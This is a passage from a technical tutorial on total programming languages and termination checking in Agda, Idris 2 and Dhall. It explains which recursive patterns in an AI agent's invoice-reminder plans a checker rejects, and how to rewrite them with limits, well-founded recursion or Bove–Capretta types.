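  get : (In -> SP In Out) -> SP In Out
  put : Out -> ∞ (SP In Out) -> SP In Out
```

A processor of type `SP In Out` reads values of type `In` and writes values of type `Out`. `get f` reads one value and passes it to `f`, which returns the rest of the processor. `put y p` writes `y` and continues with `p`. The symbol `∞`, from Agda's older notation for codata, marks the part that may go on forever. It appears only in the type of `put`, so a processor can contain infinitely many `put`s in a row but only finitely many `get`s in a row.

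This processor reports the total after every three payments:

```
collect : Nat -> Nat -> SP Nat Nat
collect zero total = put total (♯ collect 3 0)
collect (suc k) total =
  get (\ amount -> collect k (total + amount))
```

The first argument is the number of payments still to read, and `♯` postpones what follows it. If `collect 3 0` reads 50, 20 and 30, it reports 100 and starts again from zero.

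Running a processor on a stream of inputs takes two lines in the manual (`♭` resumes what `♯` postponed):

```
eat : {In Out : Set} -> SP In Out -> Stream In -> Stream Out
eat (get f) (x ∷ xs) = eat (f x) (♭ xs)
eat (put y p) xs = y ∷ ♯ eat (♭ p) xs
```

Neither recursion nor corecursion justifies `eat` alone. The first line produces no output before it calls itself, and in the second line the processor doesn't get smaller. Altenkirch and Danielsson, in *Termination Checking in the Presence of Nested Inductive and Coinductive Types*, explain how Agda's checker combines the two. It adds one more row and column to the matrices that compare arguments and treats guardedness like another argument:

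| Call in `eat` | Guardedness | Processor |
|---|---|---|
| after `get` | `=` | `<` |
| after `put` | `<` | `?` |

This is lexicographic descent with guardedness compared first. An endless chain of calls can't eventually consist only of `get`s, because the processor would have to shrink forever. The chain must therefore keep passing through `put`, and each time `eat` delivers another report. `collect` passes the check for a similar reason, except that the number of payments left to read shrinks instead of the processor.

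The check rejects a processor that only reads, which Danielsson calls `sink`. It also rejects `filter`, which passes on only the elements that meet some condition. An agent that reports only payments above 10,000 might never see one, and so never report anything. To pass the check, it could also report "nothing large" after every hundred smaller payments.

This restriction excludes fewer programs than one might expect. *Representations of Stream Processors Using Nested Fixed Points* (Hancock, Pattinson and Ghani, 2009), which introduced the type, proves that a stream processor exists for every function from streams to streams in which any finite part of the output depends on only a finite part of the input. A program that produces its output bit by bit can compute only functions of this kind, since it would otherwise have to read the whole infinite input before producing some part of its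 output. The paper also shows how to combine two processors into one, so if a third agent reads the reports and writes monthly summaries, the combined processor will still read only finitely many payments between summaries.

The number of payments the agent reads before it reports may have no fixed limit, just as the length of a plan may not, since the first payment could determine how many more it reads. The guarantee also assumes, as for any plan tree, that every read returns. If customers stop paying, `collect` waits for its next payment and the accountant gets no report. The executor could add a message to the input at the end of each day, but a processor that reads until it sees this message would fail the check, because the types don't rule out an endless run of payments before it. The firm can solve this by changing the input type to `List Payment`, with one list for each day. A list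 is finite, so the agent can read one, add it up and report. The executor then has to close the list every evening, even if it is empty.

The two kinds of recursion are harder to combine when the infinite part is inside the finite one. *The Size-Change Principle for Mixed Inductive and Coinductive Types* (Hyvernat, 2025) discusses an inductive type of trees in which every node holds an infinite stream of further trees. No such tree can exist, because there are no leaves from which to build one in finitely many steps. Yet a definition of a stream whose first element is a node holding that same stream is productive, because observing the stream counts as progress even though the trees never get smaller. This definition can be used to construct a value of any type, including a "proof" of any proposition. Altenkirch and Danielsson had found that Agda accepted a similar definition. Hyvernat's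 checker avoids the mistake by recording which type each piece of progress belongs to, but it works only for a simpler language than Agda.

### Computations that may never finish

A plan may also contain an ordinary calculation that the agent can't show will finish. Suppose the plan has to work out how many months a customer will need to pay off a debt in monthly instalments. If the instalment doesn't cover the interest, the customer will never pay off the debt, so a month-by-month calculation would run forever.

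Capretta (2005), in *General Recursion via Coinductive Types*, represents such a calculation as codata. It either returns a value now or takes one more step and continues. In Idris' *Control.Monad.Partial*, the type is called `Partial` and its constructors are `Now` and `Later`. The calculation for the debt could look like this:

```
months : Nat -> Nat -> Partial Nat
months debt count =
  if debt == 0
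     then Now count
     else Later (months (afterMonth debt) (count + 1))
```

`afterMonth` adds one month's interest and subtracts the instalment, stopping at zero. For a debt of 1,000 with 1 percent interest a month and an instalment of 510, the debt falls to 500 and then to 0, so the result is `Later (Later (Now 2))`. With an instalment of 10, the debt stays at 1,000 and the result is an endless series of `Later`s. Both results are values of type `Partial Nat`, and `months` is a total function because it calls itself inside `Later`.

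The checker still guarantees that each step finishes in finite time and that the calculation never crashes. The executor gets control back after every `Later`, so it can stop after 1,000 steps and report to the accountant that it found no answer. It can't conclude that no answer exists because, as Capretta points out, no program can decide in general whether such a calculation will finish.

A programmer can also prove things about a calculation's result without proving that the calculation ends. *Module Delay*, a file for the proof assistant Rocq, defines a property called `safe`, which holds if the result meets a given condition whenever the calculation ends. An agent could use this property to show that if its plan reports a number of months, that number will be enough to clear the debt.

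Idris requires a proof that the calculation ends before the programmer can turn a `Partial Nat` into an ordinary number. For `months`, the programmer could prove this for every instalment larger than the first month's interest. The plan would then have to check that the instalment exceeds that interest before using the result as a number.

None of this works for proofs. Capretta, Altenkirch and Uustalu (2005), in *Partiality is an Effect*, note that possible non-termination can be acceptable in a program but not in a proof. Idris' library includes the value `never`, an endless series of `Later`s, which has the type `Partial a` for every `a`. If `a` is the proposition that no customer receives two reminders, an agent could submit `never` as its "proof", so a reviewer has to insist on a proof of type `a` itself.

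## Which common programming patterns are rejected?

An agent used to writing Python will often write plans that a totality checker rejects. Some of these plans are dangerous, such as one that would send emails forever, and require a decision about what the plan should do instead. Others are rejected even though they would have worked, and need only a change of style.

### Following "next page" cursors

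So far the tool `ListOpen` has returned all open invoices at once, but many web services return long lists in pages. Each page comes with a cursor, a piece of text that the client sends back to get the next page. The last page has no cursor. If the billing system works this way, the plan needs a tool `ListPage`, which takes a cursor and returns a page:

```
record Page where
  constructor MkPage
  invoices : List Invoice
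  next     : Maybe Cursor

fetchAll : Cursor -> List Invoice -> Plan (List Invoice)
fetchAll cursor found =
  Call (ListPage cursor) (\page =>
    case page.next of
      Nothing => Done (found ++ page.invoices)
      Just c  => fetchAll c (found ++ page.invoices))
```

A value of type `Maybe Cursor` is either `Nothing` or `Just c`, where `c` is a cursor. The plan starts with an empty cursor and collects the invoices in `found`.

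Agda and Idris reject `fetchAll` because, as in `untilClear`, the new argument comes from the billing system, and `found` only gets longer.

The danger is real. Suppose that a bug in the billing system makes the second page's cursor point to the second page again:

| Tool call | Cursor returned | Invoices in `found` |
|---|---|---|
| `ListPage ""` | "p2" | 100 |
| `ListPage "p2"` | "p2" | 200 |
| `ListPage "p2"` | "p2" | 300 |

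The plan never reaches `Done`, and the list grows until the computer runs out of memory. A plan that sent reminders after each page would do more harm, because it would email the customers on the second page repeatedly. Such a plan can keep running even when the system has no bugs, if new records arrive faster than the plan reads them. This is unlikely for invoices but quite possible for a log of website visits.

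A test file for the first version of Idris, published on Hackage, contains a similar loop, `echo2`, which repeats until the input is "quit". Idris reports it as "possibly not total" because it calls itself. Whether `echo2` ends depends on the user, just as whether `fetchAll` ends depends on the billing system.

The smallest rewrite adds a limit on the number of pages:

```
fetchUpTo : Nat -> Cursor -> List Invoice -> Plan (List Invoice)
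fetchUpTo Z cursor found = Done found
fetchUpTo (S k) cursor found =
  Call (ListPage cursor) (\page =>
    case page.next of
      Nothing => Done (found ++ page.invoices)
      Just c  => fetchUpTo k c (found ++ page.invoices))
```

This passes because `k` is a part of `S k`, but it changes what the plan means. Suppose the limit is 20 pages of 100 invoices and the firm has 2,340 open invoices. The plan returns 2,000 of them and omits the other 340. Later steps can't detect the omission, because the plan returns `Done found` whether or not the list is complete.

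A more informative result type solves this:

```
data Fetched = Complete (List Invoice)
             | Stopped (List Invoice) Cursor
```

`fetchUpTo` can now return `Complete` after the last page and `Stopped` at the limit. The coverage check requires the rest of the plan to handle both cases. After `Stopped`, the plan might send the reminders it can and save the cursor for tomorrow, or it might send nothing until a person has investigated. The checker can't determine which is better, but it forces the agent to write down a choice that a reviewer can read.

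The checker would still reject the plan if it remembered all earlier cursors and stopped when one came back. That would catch the bug in the example, but a faulty server could return a new cursor every time, so the plan might never end. The checker does accept a plan that first asks the billing system for the number of pages and counts down from the answer. The limit then fits the data, although a server that wrongly reports a billion pages would still keep the plan running for a very long time.

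The firm can also, and with Dhall must, put the loop in the executor, so that a single `ListOpen` call in the plan fetches every page. The plan then passes unchanged, but the executor can get stuck on the same repeated cursor.

### Retries and countdowns

A plan that repeats a reminder until the mail server accepts it fails the check because nothing changes between attempts. This plan, too, could run forever, since the server may never accept a misspelled address. The same applies to polling, which means repeatedly asking a system whether a job has finished. The smallest rewrite adds a count of remaining attempts that goes down each time, as in `retry`, and a result that lets the rest of the plan detect when the attempts have run out.

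The countdown itself can cause a false alarm if the agent picks the wrong type of number:

```
sendUpTo : Bits32 -> Invoice -> Plan Bool
sendUpTo 0 inv = Done False
sendUpTo n inv =
  Call (Remind inv) (\ok =>
    if ok then Done True else sendUpTo (n - 1) inv)
```

`Bits32` is a machine integer from 0 to 4,294,967,295, stored in 32 bits. `sendUpTo` makes at most n calls, but Idris can't establish this. *Notes on Totality Checking*, a chapter of an Idris 2 tutorial, explains why, using a function that builds a list of n copies of a value. A `Bits32` has no constructor like `S` for a function to remove, and the checker can't analyse subtraction on it because subtraction is a primitive operation, not Idris code. In principle, the compiler could contain laws about such operations, but nobody has added any for most of them yet.

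A law that n − 1 is always smaller than n would be false, because 0 − 1 wraps around to 4,294,967,295. `sendUpTo` is safe only because its first equation handles 0. If it subtracted 2 each time, a run starting at 3 would go to 1, then to 4,294,967,295, and then through the odd numbers forever without reaching 0.

The smallest rewrite changes the type to `Nat`, matches on `S k`, and passes `k` to the recursive call. This barely slows the program, because the compiler turns natural numbers into ordinary integers. If a tool returns a machine integer, the plan can convert it once before the loop starts.

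AILANG, a language designed for AI authors, has a more permissive rule. According to its design notes, the compiler accepts a factorial function that calls itself on n − 1 and rejects a function that calls itself on n + 1. The reason given for accepting the factorial function is that n − 1 < n, but this doesn't prove that it terminates, because integers can decrease forever. The function terminates because it first tests whether n ≤ 0, so a safe checker would also have to account for that test.

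### Recursion through `map` over a tree of subtasks

An agent may divide a large job into subtasks, some of which have subtasks of their own. This function adds up the time estimates for a whole job:

```
data Task = MkTask Nat (List Task)

minutes : Task -> Nat
minutes (MkTask own subs) = own + sum (map minutes subs)
```

`map` applies `minutes` to each subtask. Every subtask is part of the original task, so `minutes` always terminates, but Agda and Idris reject it because the recursive reference to `minutes` has no argument that the checker could compare with `MkTask own subs`. Only the definition of `map` shows where the arguments come from. According to *Notes on Totality Checking*, which uses the same pattern to count the nodes of a tree, how to make a checker infer this seems to be an open research question.

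The checker can't accept every use of `map`. The expression `map minutes [MkTask own subs]` looks almost the same, but it passes the whole task back to `minutes`, which would then never finish.

For the original function the rejection is a false alarm, and the smallest rewrite spells out what `map` and `sum` do:

```
mutual
  minutes : Task -> Nat
  minutes (MkTask own subs) = own + minutesAll subs

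  minutesAll : List Task -> Nat
  minutesAll []          = 0
  minutesAll (t :: rest) = minutes t + minutesAll rest
```

Every chain of calls that returns to `minutes` now arrives with a visibly smaller task, so both functions pass.

The tutorial recommends this rewrite but says it is sometimes too cumbersome. To print such a tree, a programmer would have to rewrite the library's code for printing lists, so the tutorial instead uses an assertion that silences the checker. Repetitive code is less of a burden for an agent, so an agent should probably write it out rather than use the assertion.

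In Dhall, the agent can encode the tree as its own fold, as derrickturk did for a person with children:

```
let Prelude = ./Prelude/package.dhall

let Task =
      forall (Task : Type) ->
      forall (task : { own : Natural, subs : List Task } -> Task) ->
        Task

let minutes = \(t : Task) ->
      t Natural
        (\(x : { own : Natural, subs : List Natural }) ->
          x.own + Prelude.Natural.sum x.subs)

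in  minutes
```

In `minutes`, the field `subs` is a list of numbers, because the fold replaces each subtask with its total time. For example, a 5-minute task might have two subtasks of 10 and 15 minutes, and the 15-minute subtask might have a 20-minute subtask of its own. The total for the 15-minute subtask is then 15 + 20 = 35 minutes, and the total for the whole task is 5 + 10 + 35 = 50 minutes.

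Haskell's standard Dhall library can't convert recursive types automatically. To convert one with an add-on, the programmer writes a second, non-recursive version of the type, in which a parameter replaces each reference to the type itself. Haskell can derive the conversion for that version, and the add-on builds the recursive conversion from it.

### Exploring links with a list of visited nodes

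Suppose a customer belongs to a group of companies, and the agent wants to find every company in the group before it sends a reminder. Each company's record lists related companies. The links can form a circle, for example when a parent company and its subsidiary list each other, so the agent keeps a list of the companies it has already visited:

```
explore : List Company -> List Company -> List Company
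explore [] seen = seen
explore (c :: todo) seen =
  if elem c seen
     then explore todo seen
     else explore (related c ++ todo) (c :: seen)
```

`related` looks up a company's links in data that the plan has already fetched. If `seen` contains the company, `explore` skips it and `todo` gets shorter. Otherwise `explore` adds the company's links to `todo`, and both lists may grow. The matrix for that second call contains only `?`, so the checker rejects the function.

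If the data contains a finite number of companies, this is a false alarm. Each time `todo` grows, the number of unvisited companies falls by one, and otherwise `todo` gets shorter. The checker can't use this argument because the number of unvisited companies appears nowhere in the program. Passing a list of unvisited companies and filtering out each one after its visit probably wouldn't help, because filtering is what made Idris reject quicksort.

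It does help to pass a number that starts at the total number of companies:

```
explore : Nat -> List Company -> List Company -> List Company
explore _ [] seen = seen
explore Z _ seen = seen
explore (S k) (c :: todo) seen =
  if elem c seen
     then explore (S k) todo seen
     else explore k (related c ++ todo) (c :: seen)
```

In each recursive call, either the number falls or it stays the same while `todo` gets shorter, so the function passes by lexicographic descent. Suppose company A links to B and C, B links to A, and C links to B. A search that starts at A runs like this:

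| Number | `todo` | `seen` | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | | visit A |
| 2 | B, C | A | visit B |
| 1 | A, C | B, A | skip A |
| 1 | C | B, A | visit C |
| 0 | B | C, B, A | stop |

The search stops with B still in `todo`, but the result is complete because the number can reach zero only after the search has visited every company in the data. Unlike the page limit, this limit never changes the answer.

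If the plan has to fetch each set of links through a tool call, the rejection prevents a real problem, because the search may never end. A website can have endlessly many pages, for instance if it has a calendar in which every month links to the next. Each page is new, so keeping a list of visited pages doesn't stop the search. The agent has to choose a limit without knowing the number of pages, and its plan needs a result like `Stopped` for searches that reach the limit.

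Dhall can explore a graph with a fold that runs for a fixed number of rounds. Because Dhall can't compare texts, the plan can recognise visited companies by their numbers but not visited web pages by their addresses. The firm could add text comparison to its own interpreter, as the Dhall tutorial shows for comparing numbers. Ordinary Dhall tools would then reject the plan for containing an unknown name, and the reviewer would need the firm's version to read it.

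### Missing elements and failed lookups

Code that takes the first element of a list, or uses the result of a lookup, often has no case for when there is nothing to return. Suppose `findAddress` returns a customer's email address if the firm has one:

```
remindOne : Invoice -> Plan Bool
remindOne inv = do
  Just address <- findAddress inv.customer
  sendTo address inv
```

The `do` notation runs the two steps in order, and `Just address <-` takes the address out of the result. The function has no case for `Nothing`, so Idris rejects it. The missing case can usually occur, as with the twelfth invoice, which had no due date.

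The Idris tutorial has an example with the same gap, a function that reads two numbers from the keyboard. It closes the gap by adding the missing case to the end of the line:

`Just address <- findAddress inv.customer | Nothing => Done False`

When the missing case is in a helper function, the Idris error message includes the helper's name. For example, if a value uses an incomplete function `hd`, the message is "not covering due to call to function", followed by the name of that function. An agent can therefore go straight to the definition it has to repair.

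The alarm can also be false. A plan might test that the list of late invoices isn't empty and only then take its first element. This is safe, but the checker doesn't connect the test with the later step. Matching on the list does both at once:

```
case late of
  []         => Done ()
  (inv :: _) => remindFirst inv
```

Dhall's library prevents the crash. `List/head` returns `None Natural` for an empty list of natural numbers, and the plan has to handle that value. For union types that the programmer defines, `merge` requires one handler for each alternative, so a forgotten case is a type error.

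The quickest way to satisfy any of these checks is to supply a default, such as an empty string in place of the missing address. The plan then passes the check but sends an email with no recipient. A reviewer should look closely at what the plan does in these cases, because the checker only requires the plan to include them.

### Types that store functions on themselves

Suppose a plan uses several helpers, each of which can pass an invoice on to a colleague. An agent might represent a helper by the function it performs:

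```
data Helper : Type where
  MkHelper : (Helper -> Invoice -> Plan ()) -> Helper

ask : Helper -> Invoice -> Plan ()
ask (MkHelper f) inv = f (MkHelper f) inv
```

`Helper` isn't strictly positive, and it poses the same danger as `Bad` because the term `ask (MkHelper ask) inv` reduces to itself forever without making a tool call.

Agda's *Positivity Checking* has a shorter example, a type `D` with the constructor `lam : (D → D) → D`, which Agda accepts only if the programmer switches the check off. The same page shows what happens to proofs if the programmer wrongly declares such a type safe, using a type that stores functions from itself to the empty type, which has no values.

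1. Take any value of `D`. It contains a function, and applying that function to the value itself would give a value of the empty type. So `D` can't have any values.
2. Step 1 is itself a function from `D` to the empty type. Storing it in `D` gives a value of `D`.
3. Applying step 1 to this value gives a value of the empty type, from which one can prove anything.

To avoid the forbidden type, the agent can store names instead of functions:

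```
data Helper = Billing | Support

ask : Nat -> Helper -> Invoice -> Plan ()
ask Z _ inv = Call (Store "No helper succeeded") (\_ => Done ())
ask (S k) Billing inv =
  Call (Remind inv) (\ok =>
    if ok then Done () else ask k Support inv)
ask (S k) Support inv = ask k Billing inv
```

One function now defines what each helper does. Two helpers that keep passing an invoice back and forth do so through ordinary recursion, which the termination check can examine, and the number limits how often they can do it. The agent has to list all the helpers in advance, so it can't create new ones while the plan runs, which is an advantage for a reviewer.

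### Do most algorithms survive?

Turner estimated that about 80 percent of ordinary algorithms already have the required form. He found that he could rewrite many of the rest without making them slower by introducing an intermediate data structure, and he conjectured that, with practice, this would always be possible. His rule was stricter than those of Agda and Idris 2, so their checkers should reject somewhat fewer algorithms.

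Quicksort is his first example. He replaces it with treesort, which inserts the elements one by one into a tree and then reads them out in order. At each node, smaller elements go left and the others go right. To sort four invoices that are 31, 45, 12 and 60 days late, quicksort compares 31 with each of the others, then 45 with 60. Treesort puts 31 at the top, compares 45 and 12 with it, and compares 60 with 31, then 45. The comparisons are the same, but treesort's recursive calls are on subtrees, which the checker recognises as smaller.

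He also rewrites a fast method for computing powers. The usual program halves the exponent in each step, and half of n isn't a part of n in the checker's sense. Turner first converts the exponent into a list of binary digits, starting with the lowest, and then goes through that list. In Idris, his program looks like this:

```
data Bit = On | Off

pow : Nat -> List Bit -> Nat
pow x [] = 1
pow x (On :: rest)  = x * pow (x * x) rest
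pow x (Off :: rest) = pow (x * x) rest
```

The number 13 is 1101 in binary, so its list is `[On, Off, On, On]`. To compute 3¹³, the function goes through the powers 3, 9, 81 and 6,561 and multiplies those whose digit is `On`:

3 × 81 × 6,561 = 1,594,323

This takes four steps instead of thirteen. However, Turner assumes that the language has a built-in function for producing the binary digits. Without one, the programmer would have to write it, and the obvious way is to keep halving the number. The data structure makes `pow` pass, but part of the difficulty has moved into the built-in function.

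For everything else, Turner suggests a "sledge-hammer approach". If the programmer can compute an upper bound on the number of steps, the function can take that bound as an extra argument and count down from it. He considers this inelegant but thinks it makes his conjecture more plausible. The rewritten `explore` uses this method.

Turner lists Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor as difficult to express naturally under his rule. The algorithm replaces a pair of numbers (a, b) with b and the remainder of a divided by b, until the second number is zero. For 48 and 18, the pairs are (48, 18), (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), so the answer is 6. The remainder is always smaller than b, but a checker that compares arguments by their parts can't establish that. Since the second number falls by at least one in each step, a countdown starting at b allows enough steps to finish. In this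 example, the countdown starts at 18 and still has 15 left when the algorithm finishes.

In his 2004 paper, Turner also points to Walther recursion, a more general rule than primitive recursion. A checker that follows it also identifies functions that never return anything larger than their argument, so fewer programs need rewriting.

AILANG's design notes give some support to Turner's claim from outside his own examples. AILANG has no loops at all, and the notes list five common kinds of Python loop with replacements:

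| Loop in Python | Replacement in AILANG |
|---|---|
| do something n times | `forEach` over a range of numbers |
| add up a list | `foldl` |
| find the first match | `find`, which may return nothing |
| keep a running total | `scanl` |
| select and transform elements | `filter` and `map` |

Each replacement is about as long as the loop or shorter. But in all five, the program has the whole list or the number of rounds before it starts. None of them follows cursors or repeats a call until it succeeds.

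Turner's claim holds up well for the part of a plan that only computes. The machine-integer countdown, the tree of subtasks and the search through known companies all give the same answers after a small rewrite. The claim doesn't extend to loops that depend on a tool's responses. Turner's countdown needs a bound that the programmer can compute, and nobody can compute in advance how many pages the billing system will return or when the mail server will accept a message. The programmer therefore has to guess a limit, and what the plan does when it reaches that limit becomes part of its behaviour.

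His estimate of 80 percent is therefore weak evidence about agent plans, in which tool calls drive many of the loops. Rejection is also most useful for these loops, because they really can run forever.

The Idris entries in the table below apply to functions marked `total`. The Agda entries on recursion follow from the structural recursion rule in Agda's manual.

| Pattern | Agda | Idris 2 | Dhall |
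|---|---|---|---|
| Follow cursors until none is left | rejects; passes with a page limit | rejects; passes with a page limit | no tool calls during evaluation; the executor must fetch the pages |
| Repeat a call until it succeeds | rejects; passes with a limit on attempts | rejects; passes with a limit on attempts | no tool calls during evaluation; the executor must repeat the call |
| Count down a machine integer with `n - 1` | rejects; passes with `Nat` and `suc` | rejects; passes with `Nat` and `S` | no recursion; `Natural/fold` repeats a step n times |
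| Recurse through `map` over a tree | rejects; passes with two functions that call each other | rejects; passes with two functions that call each other | no recursive types; works if the tree is encoded as a fold |
| Explore links with a list of visited nodes | rejects; passes with a countdown | rejects; passes with a countdown | no recursion; a fold works for numbered nodes but not for text links |
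| Take the first element without a case for the empty list | rejects; passes with the missing case | rejects; passes with the missing case | `List/head` returns an optional value |
| Store functions that take the same type | rejects the type | rejects total functions that use the type | no recursive types |

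## Can every plan that terminates be written in a total language?

A programmer can write nearly every terminating plan in a total language, but "write" can mean two things here. The programmer may write a different program that computes the same function, such as `explore` with a countdown, or keep the original program mostly unchanged and add a proof that it terminates.

Many different programs can compute the same function. Turner cites Kurt Gödel's 1958 result about System T, a very small total language with only numbers, functions and primitive recursion. Because its functions can take and return other functions, System T can express every function on numbers that one can prove total in first-order arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers. Anyone who can explain why a calculation always ends can usually turn the explanation into such a proof.

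Gödel's result is about functions, not algorithms, so the accepted program may be slower or harder to read than the original. Adding a proof avoids this because the algorithm stays the same.

### Finding a faulty invoice

Suppose the firm uploads invoices to an accounting system in batches. The system rejects a whole batch if any invoice in it is faulty, and it doesn't report which one. A new tool, `Check`, submits a batch for a trial run and returns `True` if the system accepts it. Once a batch has failed, the agent can check half of it, keep a half that must contain a fault, and repeat:

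```
left : List a -> List a
left (x :: y :: rest) = x :: left rest
left short = short

right : List a -> List a
right (x :: y :: rest) = y :: right rest
right short = []

findBad : List Invoice -> Plan (Maybe Invoice)
findBad []    = Done Nothing
findBad [inv] = Done (Just inv)
findBad invs  =
  Call (Check (left invs)) (\ok =>
    if ok then findBad (right invs) else findBad (left invs))
```

`left` and `right` deal the invoices into two piles, like cards. If the batch has eight invoices and number 6 is faulty, the plan runs like this:

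| Invoices under suspicion | Length | `Check` | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | `True` |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | 2, 6 | `False` |
| 2, 6 | 2 | 2 | `True` |
| 6 | 1 | | |

This takes three checks, whereas checking the invoices one by one could take seven. For a batch of 1,000, the plan needs at most ten.

`findBad` terminates whatever the accounting system answers, because the answer only decides which pile to keep and both piles are shorter than the batch. Idris still rejects it. The checker enters a `?` for both `left invs` and `right invs` because each is the result of a function rather than a part of `invs`.

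A countdown from eight would make the plan pass, but the agent would have to write an equation for when the countdown runs out, and the reviewer would have to work out that this equation never applies. With a proof, the plan doesn't need that equation.

### Proving that the halves are shorter

*More Inequalities*, a tutorial chapter for the proof assistant Lean, shows that the halves of a list are not always shorter than the list. Its example is merge sort, which splits lists in the same way. Half of an empty list is empty, and one half of a one-element list is the list itself. The tutorial therefore proves first that a half is never longer than the list, and then that it is strictly shorter if the list has at least two elements.

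In Idris, the proof for `left` looks like this:

```
leftFits : (xs : List a) -> LTE (length (left xs)) (length xs)
leftFits []  = LTEZero
leftFits [x] = LTESucc LTEZero
leftFits (x :: y :: rest) =
  LTESucc (lteSuccRight (leftFits rest))
```

A value of type `LTE m n` is a proof that m ≤ n. `LTEZero` proves that 0 is at most any number, `LTESucc` adds one to both sides, and `lteSuccRight` adds one to the right side only. In the last equation, `left` keeps one of the first two elements, so the half grows by one while the list grows by two. The proof for `right`, `rightFits`, differs only in the one-element case, where it uses `LTEZero`.

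The plan itself needs a small change:

```
search : (invs : List Invoice) ->
         ((ys : List Invoice) -> Smaller ys invs ->
            Plan (Maybe Invoice)) ->
         Plan (Maybe Invoice)
search []    again = Done Nothing
search [inv] again = Done (Just inv)
search (x :: y :: rest) again =
  Call (Check (x :: left rest)) (\ok =>
    if ok
       then again (y :: right rest)
                  (LTESucc (LTESucc (rightFits rest)))
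       else again (x :: left rest)
                  (LTESucc (LTESucc (leftFits rest))))

findBad : List Invoice -> Plan (Maybe Invoice)
findBad = sizeRec search
```

`search` calls its argument `again` where the old `findBad` called itself. `again` takes a list and a proof that this list is shorter than `invs`. The function `sizeRec`, from Idris' library file *Control.WellFounded*, turns `search` into a loop by supplying `again`.

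The proof also protects against a real bug, which is leaving out the case for one-element lists. According to a comment in *MergeSort*, a sorting program with a machine-checked termination proof, the program would run forever without that case. Without it, `findBad` would also keep checking the faulty invoice forever. The agent couldn't complete the termination proof for such a plan, because in `search` it would have to prove that a one-element list is shorter than itself, which is impossible.

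### What the accessibility argument does

`sizeRec` must itself pass the termination check, although the lists it handles aren't parts of one another. It does so by recursion on a different value, a proof that the list is accessible. A list is accessible if every shorter list is accessible. Simplified to lists of invoices, the library's definitions amount to this:

```
data Acc : List Invoice -> Type where
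  MkAcc : ((ys : List Invoice) -> Smaller ys xs -> Acc ys) ->
          Acc xs

run : (xs : List Invoice) -> Acc xs -> Plan (Maybe Invoice)
run xs (MkAcc f) =
  search xs (\ys, shorter => run ys (f ys shorter))
```

The definition of accessibility refers to itself, but it has a starting point. The empty list is accessible because no list is shorter. A one-element list is then accessible because only the empty list is shorter, and the same reasoning extends to every length. The library turns this argument into a function that produces an accessibility proof for any list.

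In `run`, the value `MkAcc f` contains the function `f`, and the recursive call receives a result of `f`. The checker treats this result as smaller than `MkAcc f`, by the same rule that lets `calls` walk through a plan tree. For the batch of eight, `run` starts with an accessibility proof for eight invoices. When `search` passes four invoices to `again`, with a proof that 4 < 8, `f` returns the accessibility proof for those four. `run` gets the proof for two invoices from the proof for four, and the proof for a single invoice from the proof for two.

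Programmers call this technique well-founded recursion. An ordering is "well-founded" if it has no endless chain of ever smaller values. The technique works with any such ordering, not only with ordering by the length of a list.

The accessibility proof adds no work at run time, because the library marks it with a 0 and Idris therefore removes it from the compiled program. However, the proof can make a plan harder for a reviewer to simplify. The Agda standard library's *Induction.agda* defines a function that halves a number by well-founded recursion, and shows how the compiler reduces `half (2 + n)` to `1 + half n`. This takes eleven steps, while an ordinary recursive definition needs one.

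Lean handles much of this automatically. The programmer names a quantity that should fall, such as the length of the list, and the compiler tries to prove that it does. In the merge sort tutorial, Lean first reports that the function isn't structurally recursive. Once the programmer has named the length, Lean shows the exact inequality it couldn't prove, so an agent would know which proof to add.

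### Turning "this input terminates" into a type

Well-founded recursion requires the programmer to find a suitable ordering, which takes ingenuity, according to *Extending the Calculus of Constructions with Tarski's fix-point theorem*. Bove (2001) writes in *Simple General Recursion in Type Theory* that the resulting code is often unnecessarily long and complicated. Well-founded recursion also fails for functions that terminate on only some inputs.

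Bove and Capretta (2005), in *Modelling general recursion in type theory*, instead derive a data type from the function's own equations. A value of this type is a proof that the function ends on a particular input. The calculation of how many months a customer needs to pay off a debt shows how this works:

```
data Ends : Nat -> Type where
  Paid : Ends 0
  More : Ends (afterMonth (S d)) -> Ends (S d)

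months : (debt : Nat) -> Ends debt -> Nat
months 0     Paid     = 0
months (S d) (More p) = 1 + months (afterMonth (S d)) p
```

`Ends` has one constructor for each equation of `months`. A debt of zero ends immediately. Any other debt ends if the debt after one more month ends. `months` takes the `Ends` proof as a second argument and removes one constructor from it in each call, so the termination checker accepts it as structural recursion.

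At the same interest rate as before, two instalments of 510 clear a debt of 1,000, so `More (More Paid)` is a proof of `Ends 1000`. With an instalment of 10, the debt stays at 1,000, so a proof of `Ends 1000` would have to contain another proof of `Ends 1000`, and so on forever. Such a proof can't be built in finitely many steps, so the plan can't call `months` on this debt.

Bove's (2002) talk *Modelling General Recursion in Type Theory* lists as an advantage of the method that the termination proof stays separate from the program. One can prove other facts about a function before proving that it terminates, or without ever doing so. An agent could submit `months` first and later use well-founded recursion to prove that it terminates for all large enough instalments.

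Functions that call themselves on their own results are harder. McBride gives the example

```
fusc zero    = zero
fusc (suc n) = suc (fusc (fusc n))
```

which returns its argument unchanged, in a roundabout way. To state that the outer call ends, the data type has to mention the result of the inner call, so it depends on the function, which in turn depends on the type. Bove and Capretta, in *Nested General Recursion and Partiality in Type Theory*, define the two at the same time, which ordinary type theory doesn't allow but some extensions of it do.

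### Recursive calls as requests

McBride's own method postpones the question of termination. He treats a recursive call the way a plan tree treats a tool call, as a request that something else will answer. For the debt, this gives

```
data Rec : Type where
  Return : Nat -> Rec
  Ask    : Nat -> (Nat -> Rec) -> Rec

months : Nat -> Rec
months 0     = Return 0
months (S d) =
  Ask (afterMonth (S d)) (\m => Return (1 + m))
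```

This version of `months` never calls itself. For a debt of 1,000 and an instalment of 510, it returns a tree that requests the answer for 500 and adds one to it. The definition is total because it describes only one step of the calculation.

The programmer then chooses how to answer the requests. McBride describes several ways to do this within a total language. One gives the calculation a limited supply of "petrol" and uses up a unit for each recursive call. Another produces the delay type's series of `Later`s. A third computes Bove and Capretta's data type from the description, so nobody has to write it by hand.

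| How the program answers requests | Instalment of 510 | Instalment of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| with limited petrol | `Just 2` with at least two units | `Nothing`, however large the supply |
| with one `Later` per request | `Later (Later (Now 2))` | `Later` forever |
| with a proof that the calculation ends | 2 | no proof exists |

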